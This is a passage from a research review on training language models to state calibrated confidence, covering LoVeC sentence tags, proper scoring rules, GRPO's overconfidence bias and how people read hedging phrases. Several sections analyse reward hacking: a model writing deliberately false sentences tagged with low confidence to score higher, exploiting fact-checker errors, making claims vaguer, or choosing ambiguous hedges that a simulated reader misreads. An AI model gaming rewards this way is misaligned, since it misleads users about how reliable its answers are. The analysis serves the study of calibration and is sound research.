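A larger test had a similar problem. In *Earnings2Insights* (Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues, 2025), people decided whether to buy or sell a company's stock after reading reports that 12 competing systems wrote about its earnings calls. Depending on the system, 46% to 58% of the decisions were right. The system whose readers made the second-best decisions got the lowest ratings from a language-model judge, and Takayanagi and colleagues concluded that such judges miss what helps investors. Across the 12 systems, decision accuracy has a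 rank correlation of −0.24 with the judge's ratings and 0.36 with readers' own ratings. But each system's accuracy rests on at most 192 decisions, so chance alone could produce much of the spread between systems, and the ranking by decisions may be too unreliable to show that the judge was wrong.

### Risk tolerance, noise and credit

A reader's decision also depends on the penalty for being wrong. A reader who is 75% sure should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but decline if the penalty is ten times the reward. As with LACIE, a writer trained on decisions with the lower penalty only has to get the reader past one threshold, here 50%. The same confident text could then lead a reader who faces the higher penalty to answer when she should decline.

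Language models are poor at playing readers with different penalties, so simulating such readers is a weak remedy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or decline difficult questions, with one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, yet the models almost never declined. When the researchers calculated each decision from the model's stated confidence and the penalty, all ten scored better on the hardest set under high penalties. The same calculation would work for a simulated reader. A program can use the reader's forecast to calculate the best decision for any penalty, but it can't recover the forecast from a decision made under one penalty. This is a good reason to keep asking simulated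 readers for probabilities even when the goal is better decisions.

Real decisions avoid that problem, but each one gives little information. An experimenter needs about 1,500 decisions per version to detect that one version of a text raises correct decisions from 60% to 65%. Reinforcement learning compares many thousands of texts, so Shu and colleagues trained against a simulator and used people only to fit and test the simulator.

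Identifying which part of a text deserves credit for a decision is also difficult. If a market report mentions 20 companies, an investor who makes money on one of them may have relied on a single sentence or on her own experience. A reward for the whole text, as in Band and colleagues' training, also reinforces any false sentences in it. With a simulated reader, researchers can delete one sentence at a time and see whether the decision changes, but this requires another reading for every sentence and can miss sentences that matter only in combination. Shu and colleagues' hints were only two to six short bullet points about a single yes-or-no question, so their results don't show whether a decision reward could train a model to write long answers with many separate claims.

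## Methods that score each claim without a reader

A reward based on a reader's forecast or decision depends only on the claims that bear on the reader's question. If the writer states a confidence for every claim, a program can compare each confidence with a fact-checker's verdict, and the model can be trained without a reader. Damani and colleagues score single answers this way, and two projects from 2026 extend the idea to long texts.

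### A confidence tag on every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Caiqi Zhang, Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues trained models to end each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. In a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder, one of their models gave an 8 to a sentence about the stiffness and painful spasms, a 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the disease, and a 2 to the false claim that doctors usually treat it with antibiotics. The training mainly aims to give false sentences low scores, so they stay in the text.

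The fact-checker is a language model that reads each sentence alongside evidence from the web and rates it from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (every detail correct). Let cᵢ be the writer's confidence in sentence i and fᵢ the checker's rating, both divided by 10. For a text of n sentences, the confidence reward is

R = λ × (1/n) × Σ [ 1 + ( fᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ) ) / R_max ],

where λ and R_max only set the scale. If every rating is 0 or 10, this is the logarithmic score, averaged over the sentences.

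But the checker also gives ratings in between. It gives a 7 to a sentence that is mostly right with a minor error, so the best tag for that sentence is 7. The best tag is also 7 for a sentence with a 70% chance of being entirely right and a 30% chance of being entirely wrong. A person who sees the 7 can't tell whether the sentence has a minor error or a serious chance of being entirely wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions, using about 6,300 topics from WildHallucinations, a collection of things people had asked chatbots about. They first taught both versions the format through supervised fine-tuning on paragraphs tagged with the checker's ratings.

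- **The GRPO version** writes several tagged responses to each request and learns from their rewards. The checker is a frozen copy of the original model, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much.
- **The DPO version** learns from pairs of responses with identical sentences and different tags. The preferred response carries GPT-4o's ratings, and the other carries a random wrong number after each sentence.

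The DPO version doesn't optimize a proper scoring rule. Suppose GPT-4o rated 70% of a group of sentences 10 and the rest 0, and the writer can't tell them apart. In pairs that contrast those two tags, 10 is preferred more often. The average rating, 7, is never preferred because no sentence received it. A writer that always prints its most probable tag would therefore print 10. The method can teach intermediate confidence only because many sentences mix true and false details and receive intermediate ratings.

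### A reward for false sentences

The formula gives a false sentence tagged 0 the same reward as a true one tagged 10, so Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus for correctness. In their code, a sentence gets 31.6 points when its tag matches its rating exactly, and the bonus adds at most 1.5. A sentence with a 70% chance of being true averages 28.6 points with the honest tag, so the writer would score higher by writing a deliberately false sentence and tagging it 0. By this arithmetic, an honestly tagged sentence scores higher than a deliberately false one only if it has at least a 95% chance of being true.

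Tan and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit such rewards. Accuracy collapsed when they trained with the logarithmic score alone, as it had with the Brier score alone, and adding one point for a correct answer didn't reliably prevent this. Accuracy still fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems, and the model gave up more often on the harder questions in a set with some source passages missing. When they cut the weight of the logarithmic term to about a fifth of the correctness reward, accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone. In *LoVeC*'s code, the logarithmic term has more than four times the weight of the bonus.

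The collapse didn't happen in *LoVeC*. The average rating of Llama's sentences was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after GRPO, and the paragraphs stayed about the same length. This may be because a KL penalty kept the writer near its starting point and training lasted only one pass through the data. A longer run with a weaker penalty would carry more risk of collapse.

### Results on fixed and free text

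Zhang and colleagues tested the tags in two ways. In *free-form tagging*, the trained model writes and tags its own paragraph. In *iterative tagging*, it receives a paragraph written by the untrained model and tags one sentence at a time, with its earlier tags in context. The second test lets them compare methods on the same sentences. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for both.

The table gives the Brier score, the calibration error and the rank correlation between confidence and rating for Llama 3 8B, Meta's small open model, on fixed text. All values are multiplied by 100. LUQ is an earlier method that samples more responses to the same request and measures how well they agree with each sentence.

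| Test set and measure | Untrained model | LUQ | Fine-tuning only | *LoVeC*, GRPO | *LoVeC*, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations, Brier score | 10.8 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| WildHallucinations, calibration error | 6.0 | 21.5 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| WildHallucinations, rank correlation | 9.1 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Biographies, Brier score | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
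| Biographies, calibration error | 24.1 | 29.5 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Biographies, rank correlation | 1.2 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| PopQA, Brier score | 21.7 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| PopQA, calibration error | 23.7 | 23.2 | 25.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| PopQA, rank correlation | 4.9 | 62.5 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 |

The models had not trained on biographies or on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. On biographies, the GRPO version's calibration error was 4.2, against 29.5 for LUQ. But the two methods ranked the sentences almost equally well, with correlations of 64.7 and 63.8. LUQ's main weakness is that it doesn't put its scores on the same scale as the checker's ratings.

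A table that converts LUQ's scores into average ratings could correct much of this. The average squared gap between confidence and rating is at least the square of the average gap, or 0.295² = 0.087. Removing the squared gap would lower LUQ's Brier score on biographies from 20.0 to 11.3 or less, at least three quarters of the way to *LoVeC*'s 8.5. The table would require some fact-checked examples, but far fewer than *LoVeC*'s training. *LoVeC* would still be faster, since it tags as it writes and took about a twentieth of LUQ's time.

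The untrained model's results on WildHallucinations are another reason not to rely on calibration error. Its tags beat LUQ on both Brier score and calibration error, even though they hardly distinguished good sentences from bad ones.

The GRPO version was less well calibrated in free-form tagging, which is closer to ordinary use. On biographies its calibration error rose from 4.2 to 11.1, while the DPO version's was 6.1. Results also depended on the model. With Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the GRPO version had a higher calibration error than LUQ on PopQA's fixed text (18.1 against 15.1) but a slightly better Brier score.

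Averaging LUQ's confidence with the DPO version's raised the rank correlation on biographies from 67.4 to 72.5, so the two contain different information. It also raised the calibration error from 6.1 to 18.0, which a translation table could again reduce.

### Why the shape of the score matters

A reward based on absolute error has the same flaw as the linear penalty in the first section. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, it is highest when the writer says 100%, while quadratic and logarithmic rewards are highest at 70%. Zhang and colleagues trained the GRPO version with each of the three, with these results on fixed text from WildHallucinations:

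| Reward | Best tag for a claim true 70% of the time | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Quadratic | 7 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 55.1 |
| Linear | 10 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 54.3 |

The linear reward did worst, as the theory predicts, but its calibration error was still below the 15.2 measured after fine-tuning alone. Graded ratings probably kept the error from being larger. Absolute error is smallest at the median rating, which is close to the average when many sentences are partly right.

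Zhang and colleagues attribute the logarithmic reward's success partly to its being a proper scoring rule. The quadratic reward is proper too, so that can't explain the difference between them. A likelier reason is that the logarithmic reward penalizes extreme tags more heavily. For the 70% claim, tagging 9 instead of 7 adds 0.04 to the average quadratic penalty, and tagging 10 adds 0.09. The same changes add 0.15 and about 3.5 to the average logarithmic penalty, given the limit that *LoVeC* places on extreme confidence. The fine-tuned model was severely overconfident, so a very large penalty for tagging false claims 10 probably helped. The ablation gives one figure per reward and no range across training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

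Proper scores differ in which decisions they weight most. The Brier score suits readers whose thresholds for accepting a claim are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in the discussion of LACIE. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that thresholds concentrated near 0% and 100% give a version of the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore suits readers who care a great deal about the difference between 95% and 99%.

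In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, separately with each of five proper scores and kept everything else fixed. The model read news summaries and forecast whether events would happen, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965.

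| Reward | Where errors cost most | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | Near 0% and 100% | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | Equally everywhere | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | Somewhat more near 50% | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | At low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | Close to 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

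All five rewards are highest on average when the model reports the true probability, but the models trained on them forecast differently. Training on Beta(8,8) did little to improve calibration, probably because it gives nearly the same reward to a forecast of 5% as to one of 15%, and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The model trained on Beta(8,8) also wrote answers about seven times as long as those of the model trained on the spherical score.

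The other four Brier scores differ by only about 0.003, while training improved the score by about 0.02. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions three times each. Both rewards averaged an AUROC of 0.74 in these runs, so the Brier reward's earlier advantage disappeared. The logarithmic reward still had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst run overlapped with the Brier runs. Their statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that Brier-trained forecasts carried more information about the outcome and log-trained forecasts had less random variation. If so, the logarithmic reward would suit someone who reads one answer, and the Brier reward might suit someone who averages several, since averaging could cancel much of the random variation.

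A score can also deliberately penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that are all highest when a model states its confidence honestly, but that differ in which error they penalize more. In nearly all their experiments, models trained with light penalties for overstating confidence became more overconfident than models trained with heavy ones. A reward that is highest for honest confidence doesn't guarantee an honest model, because training may stop short of that optimum. The shape of the reward then influences whether the model overstates or understates its confidence.

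### How GRPO can undo a proper score

The training algorithm can also change the score's shape. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models overconfident even when the reward is proper.

To see why, take an event with a 70% chance of happening and a group of three forecasts, 60%, 70% and 80%, scored by the logarithmic rule. If the event happens, the three scores are close together. If it doesn't, they are more than twice as spread out, because the penalty then rises steeply with confidence. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the training signal more when the event doesn't happen. The table shows the average signal for each forecast. A positive number makes the model more likely to give that forecast.

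| Forecast | Average subtracted only | Also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The division makes training favour a forecast of 80% instead of the honest 70%, and once the forecasts have moved up, it pushes them up again.

Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in cells. The model's ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, with nearly the same accuracy. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of real events, under both the Brier and the logarithmic reward. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

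*LoVeC*'s GRPO version divides by the standard deviation. The argument doesn't apply to it exactly, because the forecasts in the example all concern the same event, while the responses in a *LoVeC* group contain different sentences. The bias may partly explain the GRPO version's higher calibration error on free text, and retraining it without the division would be a simple test.

### Calibrating first and choosing claims afterwards

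A writer that gives the antibiotics claim a low probability could leave it out. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to do this. The model reasons about the request, noting its confidence in each possible claim, then lists the claims with a probability for each. A final step keeps the claims with at least 80% confidence and turns them into an answer, with the confidence after each claim.

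One example in their prompt concerns the Haymarket riot, a clash at a labour rally in Chicago in 1886. The reasoning assigns a probability of 40% to the claim that police had killed two strikers the day before and 95% to the claim that they had killed several. The answer includes only the vaguer claim. Ideally, Band and colleagues' writer would also have included the doubtful number, with a low probability, because that helps a reader who needs to know how many people died.

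The training has three stages:

1. **Feasibility.** The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,987 examples in the new format. VeriScore, a program that checks claims against search results, had verified the claims, and a larger Llama model had adjusted the confidences to match. GRPO then rewarded claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** The model wrote four outputs for each request, and the researchers took the one with the worst Brier score. The larger Llama rewrote its confidences to fit VeriScore's verdicts and left the claims alone. DPO trained the model to prefer the corrected version.
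3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewarded each true claim with 1 point and charged 0.6 points for every claim, true or false. A claim was therefore worth making only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true. This stage trained only the wording of the claims, so that it wouldn't disturb the confidences.

Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. FactBench is a set of requests that tend to produce false answers.

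| After stage | FactBench | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 78.1%, 0.157, 0.200, 0.605 | 49.2%, 0.438, 0.446, 0.618 |
| Calibration | 82.5%, 0.159, 0.214, 0.648 | 64.7%, 0.195, 0.266, 0.688 |
| Factuality | 84.4%, 0.136, 0.195, 0.667 | 65.9%, 0.189, 0.268, 0.676 |

On biographies, accuracy rose by 15.5 percentage points in the second stage, which trained only the confidences. Better confidences presumably let the 80% threshold remove more false claims. The finished model reached 65.9% accuracy on biographies, compared with 47.1% for a model that other researchers had trained with GRPO for factuality. A model can raise its accuracy by leaving things out, so Liu and Wang also measured how many of the facts in a reference list each answer covered. They report that their model balanced accuracy and coverage better than both the original model and the factuality-trained one.

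The evidence for calibration is weaker. On FactBench, the calibration stage improved AUROC but left ECE about the same and worsened the Brier score. On biographies, the finished model did worse on all three measures than the original Llama with confidence taken from its token probabilities (ECE 0.124, Brier score 0.239, AUROC 0.691). Liu and Wang attribute the original's good scores to uniformly low confidence, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5. The two models also made different claims, which makes the comparison uneven.

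If the 65.9% refers to the claims that passed the threshold, as the setup suggests, then a third of the claims in these biographies were false, though a reader would see a confidence of 80% or more beside each one. On FactBench, a constant confidence of 84% would have had a Brier score of 0.13, better than the model's 0.195. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because ECE and the Brier score can favour a model that always states its average accuracy. This is a fair objection to ECE, but a calibrated model whose confidence separates true claims from false ones should beat a constant forecast on the Brier score.

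They also tried training for truth and calibration together, by adding a Brier term to the factuality reward. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. GRPO compares whole outputs, and those outputs differ mostly in how many of their claims are true. Under the combined reward, replacing a false claim with a true one, both at 90% confidence, gains 1.8 points. Lowering the confidence from 90% to 70% on a claim that has a 70% chance of being true gains 0.04 points on average, which was too weak a signal to learn from.

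*LoVeC*'s GRPO version seems to contradict this because it learned calibration from whole outputs. But its reward was almost entirely about confidence, so differences in truth obscured less of the signal. When Liu and Wang used GRPO for calibration alone, ECE fell from 0.157 to 0.136, matching the finished model's ECE. They considered it a failure because AUROC didn't improve.

### Replacing the reader with a fact-checker

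A fact-checker's score covers every claim in the text, unlike Band and colleagues' reward. *LoVeC* averages the scores and GRPO applies the result to the whole response, so the model still gets no separate feedback on each claim. But over many responses, repeatedly giving false sentences too much confidence lowers the average.

The writer also can't exploit a reader's misreadings, because a program copies the number directly. It could still exploit the checker, for example by writing sentences too vague or obvious to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found no signs of reward hacking in the text's length, factuality, variety or vocabulary, but these measures wouldn't detect claims becoming vaguer.

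However, the checker's mistakes affect the reward. Suppose it accepts every true claim and 20% of the false ones. A claim with a 70% chance of being true then has a 76% chance of passing, so a proper score trains the writer to state 76% confidence. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has a 28% chance of passing. The writer learns to predict whether the checker will accept a claim, and its overconfidence is greatest for the claims that are least likely to be true and most need a warning. A test that uses the same checker would miss this error and show perfect calibration.

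To check GPT-4o's ratings, two people rated 312 sentences from WildHallucinations. The average of their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's, close to the 0.91 between the two people. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings. If GPT-4o rated every sentence one point too high, the correlation would be the same and *LoVeC*'s tags would be too confident. The GRPO version learned from Llama's ratings and still did well on GPT-4o's, which is somewhat reassuring because it can't have been fitting GPT-4o's particular mistakes. When the DPO version learned from Llama's ratings instead of GPT-4o's, its calibration error on fixed text rose from 5.0 to 9.8.

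Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to flag doubtful steps in its solutions to mathematics problems, using only whether the final answer was right, without checking individual claims. On a difficult test set, hiding the flagged steps improved the ratio of correct to incorrect steps by 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google. This works because the steps of a solution depend on one another and lead to a final answer that is easy to check, which a biography lacks.

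Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and Wang tested what people believe after reading the tagged text. One of *LoVeC*'s published paragraphs describes a Supreme Court case about expert testimony. It gives an 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of scientists responsible for evaluating such evidence, and a 10 to a later sentence that correctly says the trial judge is responsible. The reward scores the two sentences separately, so it doesn't penalise the contradiction. A reader would have to decide which sentence to believe, and a reward based on her forecast would depend on that decision.

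Zhang and colleagues left Band and colleagues' method out of their comparison because it expresses uncertainty in ordinary language, which they consider unsuited to automated quantitative comparison. Band and colleagues had already converted such phrases to numbers automatically for their biographies, although the conversion adds error. Their ECE of 0.27 can't be compared directly with *LoVeC*'s 0.04 to 0.11, because the two tests used different base models and covered different people. One test also scored single claims as true or false, while the other scored whole sentences on a scale. Giving the same readers both kinds of text and then the same questions would allow a direct comparison, but nobody appears to have done this.

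## How people and models read hedging phrases

A numeric tag such as "8" leaves little room for interpretation, but Band and colleagues' writing model also uses phrases such as "I believe", and its reward then depends on how Claude interprets them. Their human readers agreed with one another about a paragraph's confidence more than they agreed with Claude. Other experiments have tested how people and models interpret many more phrases, and some have measured whether a hedge changes what people do.

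### The same phrases put to people and models

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested how 94 people and ten language models interpret sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Each reader gave the probability that Maria herself assigns to the statement, in steps of five points from 0% to 100%. The study used 14 uncertainty phrases and two kinds of statement. *Neutral* statements, like the one about Maria's boss, can't be checked, so the reader's own opinion should matter little. *Trivia* statements, such as "the capital of Peru is Lima", are plainly true or false.

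On neutral statements, two people gave the same number for a phrase only about 18% of the time. Someone who always gave the most common number for each phrase would have matched a random person 28% of the time. In the table, the error is the distance in percentage points between a reader's average number for a phrase and people's average number for it on neutral statements.

| Reader | Matches a random person, neutral | Matches, trivia | Error, neutral | Error, trivia |
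|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual person | 17.6% | 16.7% | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemini | 25.4% | 21.3% | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 22.1% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 18.9% | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 7.6% | 21.4 | 33.7 |

Seven of the ten models matched the crowd better than an individual person did, but this doesn't make them better readers than people. A model that has learned the usual meaning of a phrase gives nearly the same number every time, while people's numbers vary around it. The model therefore matches the crowd better, as anyone who always gave the most popular answer would. This means a good model can represent the average reader but not the range of readers. Sampling one model repeatedly may not reproduce that range, since GPT-4's answers varied no more at a temperature of 1 than at 0.

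A second problem is that the models' readings of a hedging phrase depended on whether the statement was true, even though they were asked only what the speaker believed. On trivia statements, the six best-matching models gave the same phrase a number 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. On 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave false statements lower numbers, by 6 to 17 points.

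A writer trained on a simulated reader could exploit this bias. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. If the writer says "50%" and the reader copies the number, the average logarithmic score is −0.69. If the writer says "possible", and the reader takes this as 75% when the claim is true and 25% when it is false, the score is −0.29 in both cases. Training would therefore favour the vaguer word. With the average gap of 7 points, the gain is only 0.07, so the risk comes mainly from a few words that the reader interprets very differently depending on whether the claim is true. Belem and colleagues didn't test Claude 2, the model on which Band and colleagues' simulated reader was based. A developer could check any simulated reader for this bias by replacing a true answer with a false one in the same sentence and seeing whether the reader's forecast changes.

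### Ratings of whole sentences

Models hedge their answers in far more ways than 14 fixed phrases cover. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Linwei Tao and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5, answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. Crowdworkers then rated how confident 10,000 sentences from these answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence.

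The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by workers who had followed the instructions carefully. If the other workers had read the sentences the same way, roughly two thirds of the 50,000 ratings should have passed this filter, but only 12,762 did. The rejected ratings may have come from careless workers or from careful ones who understood the hedges differently. Because the filter removes both, the published ratings understate how much people disagree. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

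One of their examples has no hedge: "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." Its five ratings ran from 70 to 85, with an average of 78. Band and colleagues gave every such statement a confidence of 100%. If readers took flat statements as 78%, the calibration error of their factuality baseline on TriviaQA would be 0.14 instead of 0.37, and hedging would have much less error to reduce. A single sentence can't establish that readers do this, and "how confident it sounds" isn't quite the same question as "how likely it is to be true". But the example shows how much the comparison with an unhedged model depends on telling people to read literally.

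When the researchers asked GPT-5 to rate the sentences that passed the filter, its root-mean-square error against the average human rating was 13.5 points. A far smaller model that they trained on other human ratings had an error of 7.1 points, and it took about a second to rate a test set that took GPT-5 eleven minutes. A surrogate reader trained on people's readings would probably match people better than one trained on Claude's forecasts and would take just as little compute to run, although the researchers' small model handles only single sentences.

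### From reading a hedge to relying on the answer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when it began with each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every listed rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to be.

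Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a setting closer to ordinary use. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of those groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

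| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't indicate which answers to doubt. People's accuracy still rose, because when a system is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people check its answers will help. First-person hedges only raised accuracy to about that of people who had no AI. The study shows that hedges make people more careful, but it doesn't test whether people can use well-placed hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones.

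People who saw first-person hedges also seem to have been more cautious about the answers without hedges. They were right on 73.6% of the questions where the system had not hedged, compared with 63.9% overall in the group that never saw a hedge. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. If the difference is real, it complicates Band and colleagues' definition, in which a reader's forecast depends only on the question and the text she is reading, because hedges in earlier answers may also affect her forecast.

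Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters, because only the first-person hedges had statistically significant effects on agreement and accuracy. But the two kinds didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure. They did differ in how willing people were to use the system in future, which scored 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to come back would have reason to prefer the impersonal wording, even if it informed them less well.

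### Longer answers seem more reliable

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares two estimates of the probability that a model's answer is right. One comes from the model's internal scores, and the other from people who read the model's explanation of the answer. The 301 participants read explanations of multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and of trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o.

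People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The explanations therefore left out information about reliability that the internal confidence contained.

A second experiment varied the opening hedge ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the hedge expressed more certainty. They were also more confident after long explanations (roughly 60 to 115 words) than after short ones (24 to 34 words), and more confident after short ones than after a hedge and answer alone. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

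Band and colleagues' paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel gives 75% confidence to the answer *Treasure Island*, and most of its remaining sentences are about Jim Hawkins and buried treasure. This detail will not affect a surrogate that copies the percentage, but it might leave a person more than 75% sure. An explicit number may prevent this better than "somewhat sure" does, but Steyvers and colleagues used no numbers, so their results can't show whether it does.

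The researchers also estimated what would happen if the hedge matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. In those trials, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The estimated improvement could be too large, because the researchers tuned the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" on the same data. It could also be too small, because the hedges participants saw were mostly uninformative, and people who learned that hedges were reliable might use them more.

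Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after reading the model's answer, and they were no more accurate when its hedge matched its confidence. They lacked the knowledge to find a better alternative. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The better estimates might have been useful if participants could have declined to answer or looked the answer up. Naming alternatives with their probabilities, as Band and colleagues' writer does, would also have given them other answers to consider.

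### One phrase, two readers

Suppose a claim has a 75% chance of being true and the writer calls it "probable". One reader takes this to mean 60% and another 85%. The table compares their logarithmic scores with that of someone who reads "75%" and believes it.

| Reader's belief | Score if true | Score if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.612 |
| 85% | −0.16 | −1.90 | −0.596 |
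| 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.562 |

Both readers do worse than the literal one, although their average belief, 72.5%, is nearly right. The Brier score shows where the loss comes from. If r is a reader's belief, r̄ the average belief across readers, and p the chance that the claim is true, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r̄ − p)² + Var(r).

Here the three terms are 0.1875, 0.0006 and 0.0156. Nearly all the avoidable loss is the variance, or disagreement between readers, which a writer can't remove by choosing a phrase with a better average meaning.

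A single simulated reader does not capture this loss. Suppose both people read a second phrase as 70%. That phrase gives them a better average score than "probable", −0.568 against −0.604. But a simulated reader that gives each phrase its average meaning believes 72.5% after "probable" and 70% after the second phrase, so "probable" scores higher, at −0.564 against −0.568. Training on that reader would teach the writer to use the more ambiguous phrase, whereas training on the average score of several readers who disagree as people do would teach it to use the clearer one.

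If the audience is narrow and its habits are known, such as radiologists in one hospital, training with a reader model fitted to that group would work better than training with a mixed set, because the writer could correct for how those people interpret "probable". Readers outside the group would then misread the text, so a mixed set of reader models is more useful for a public chatbot.

### Phrases as distributions

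In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC, May 2026), Yi-Fan Yeh and colleagues treat a hedging phrase as a range of readings instead of a single number. They describe the range with a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and the concentration, α + β, is higher when readers agree more.

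The first step is to build a lexicon of hedging expressions. Language models list the expressions, and an open model writes 20 sentences for each one from neutral templates such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) each score every sentence three times for how confident it sounds. The lexicon entry for an expression is the Beta distribution that best fits its roughly 180 scores.

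RALC then uses the lexicon to edit a finished answer. Suppose 16 of 20 sampled answers to a question agree.

1. The starting distribution is Beta(16, 4), with a mean of 80%.
2. A logistic curve, fitted to questions with known answers, corrects the mean. If answers with this much agreement are right 60% of the time, the distribution becomes Beta(12, 8). The concentration stays at 20.
3. The program finds the 30 expressions in the lexicon whose means are closest to 60%, then picks the five whose whole distributions are closest to Beta(12, 8).
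4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those five.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five models' answers to three sets of questions. When they used agreement between samples as the starting signal, calibration error in the rewritten text fell by 50% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam set), 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 45% on TruthfulQA. When they fitted the curve on one set and tested on another, it fell by 30% to 62%. RALC also did better than a prompt to hedge when unsure, and better than a version in which the rewriting model was given the Beta distribution but not the lexicon.

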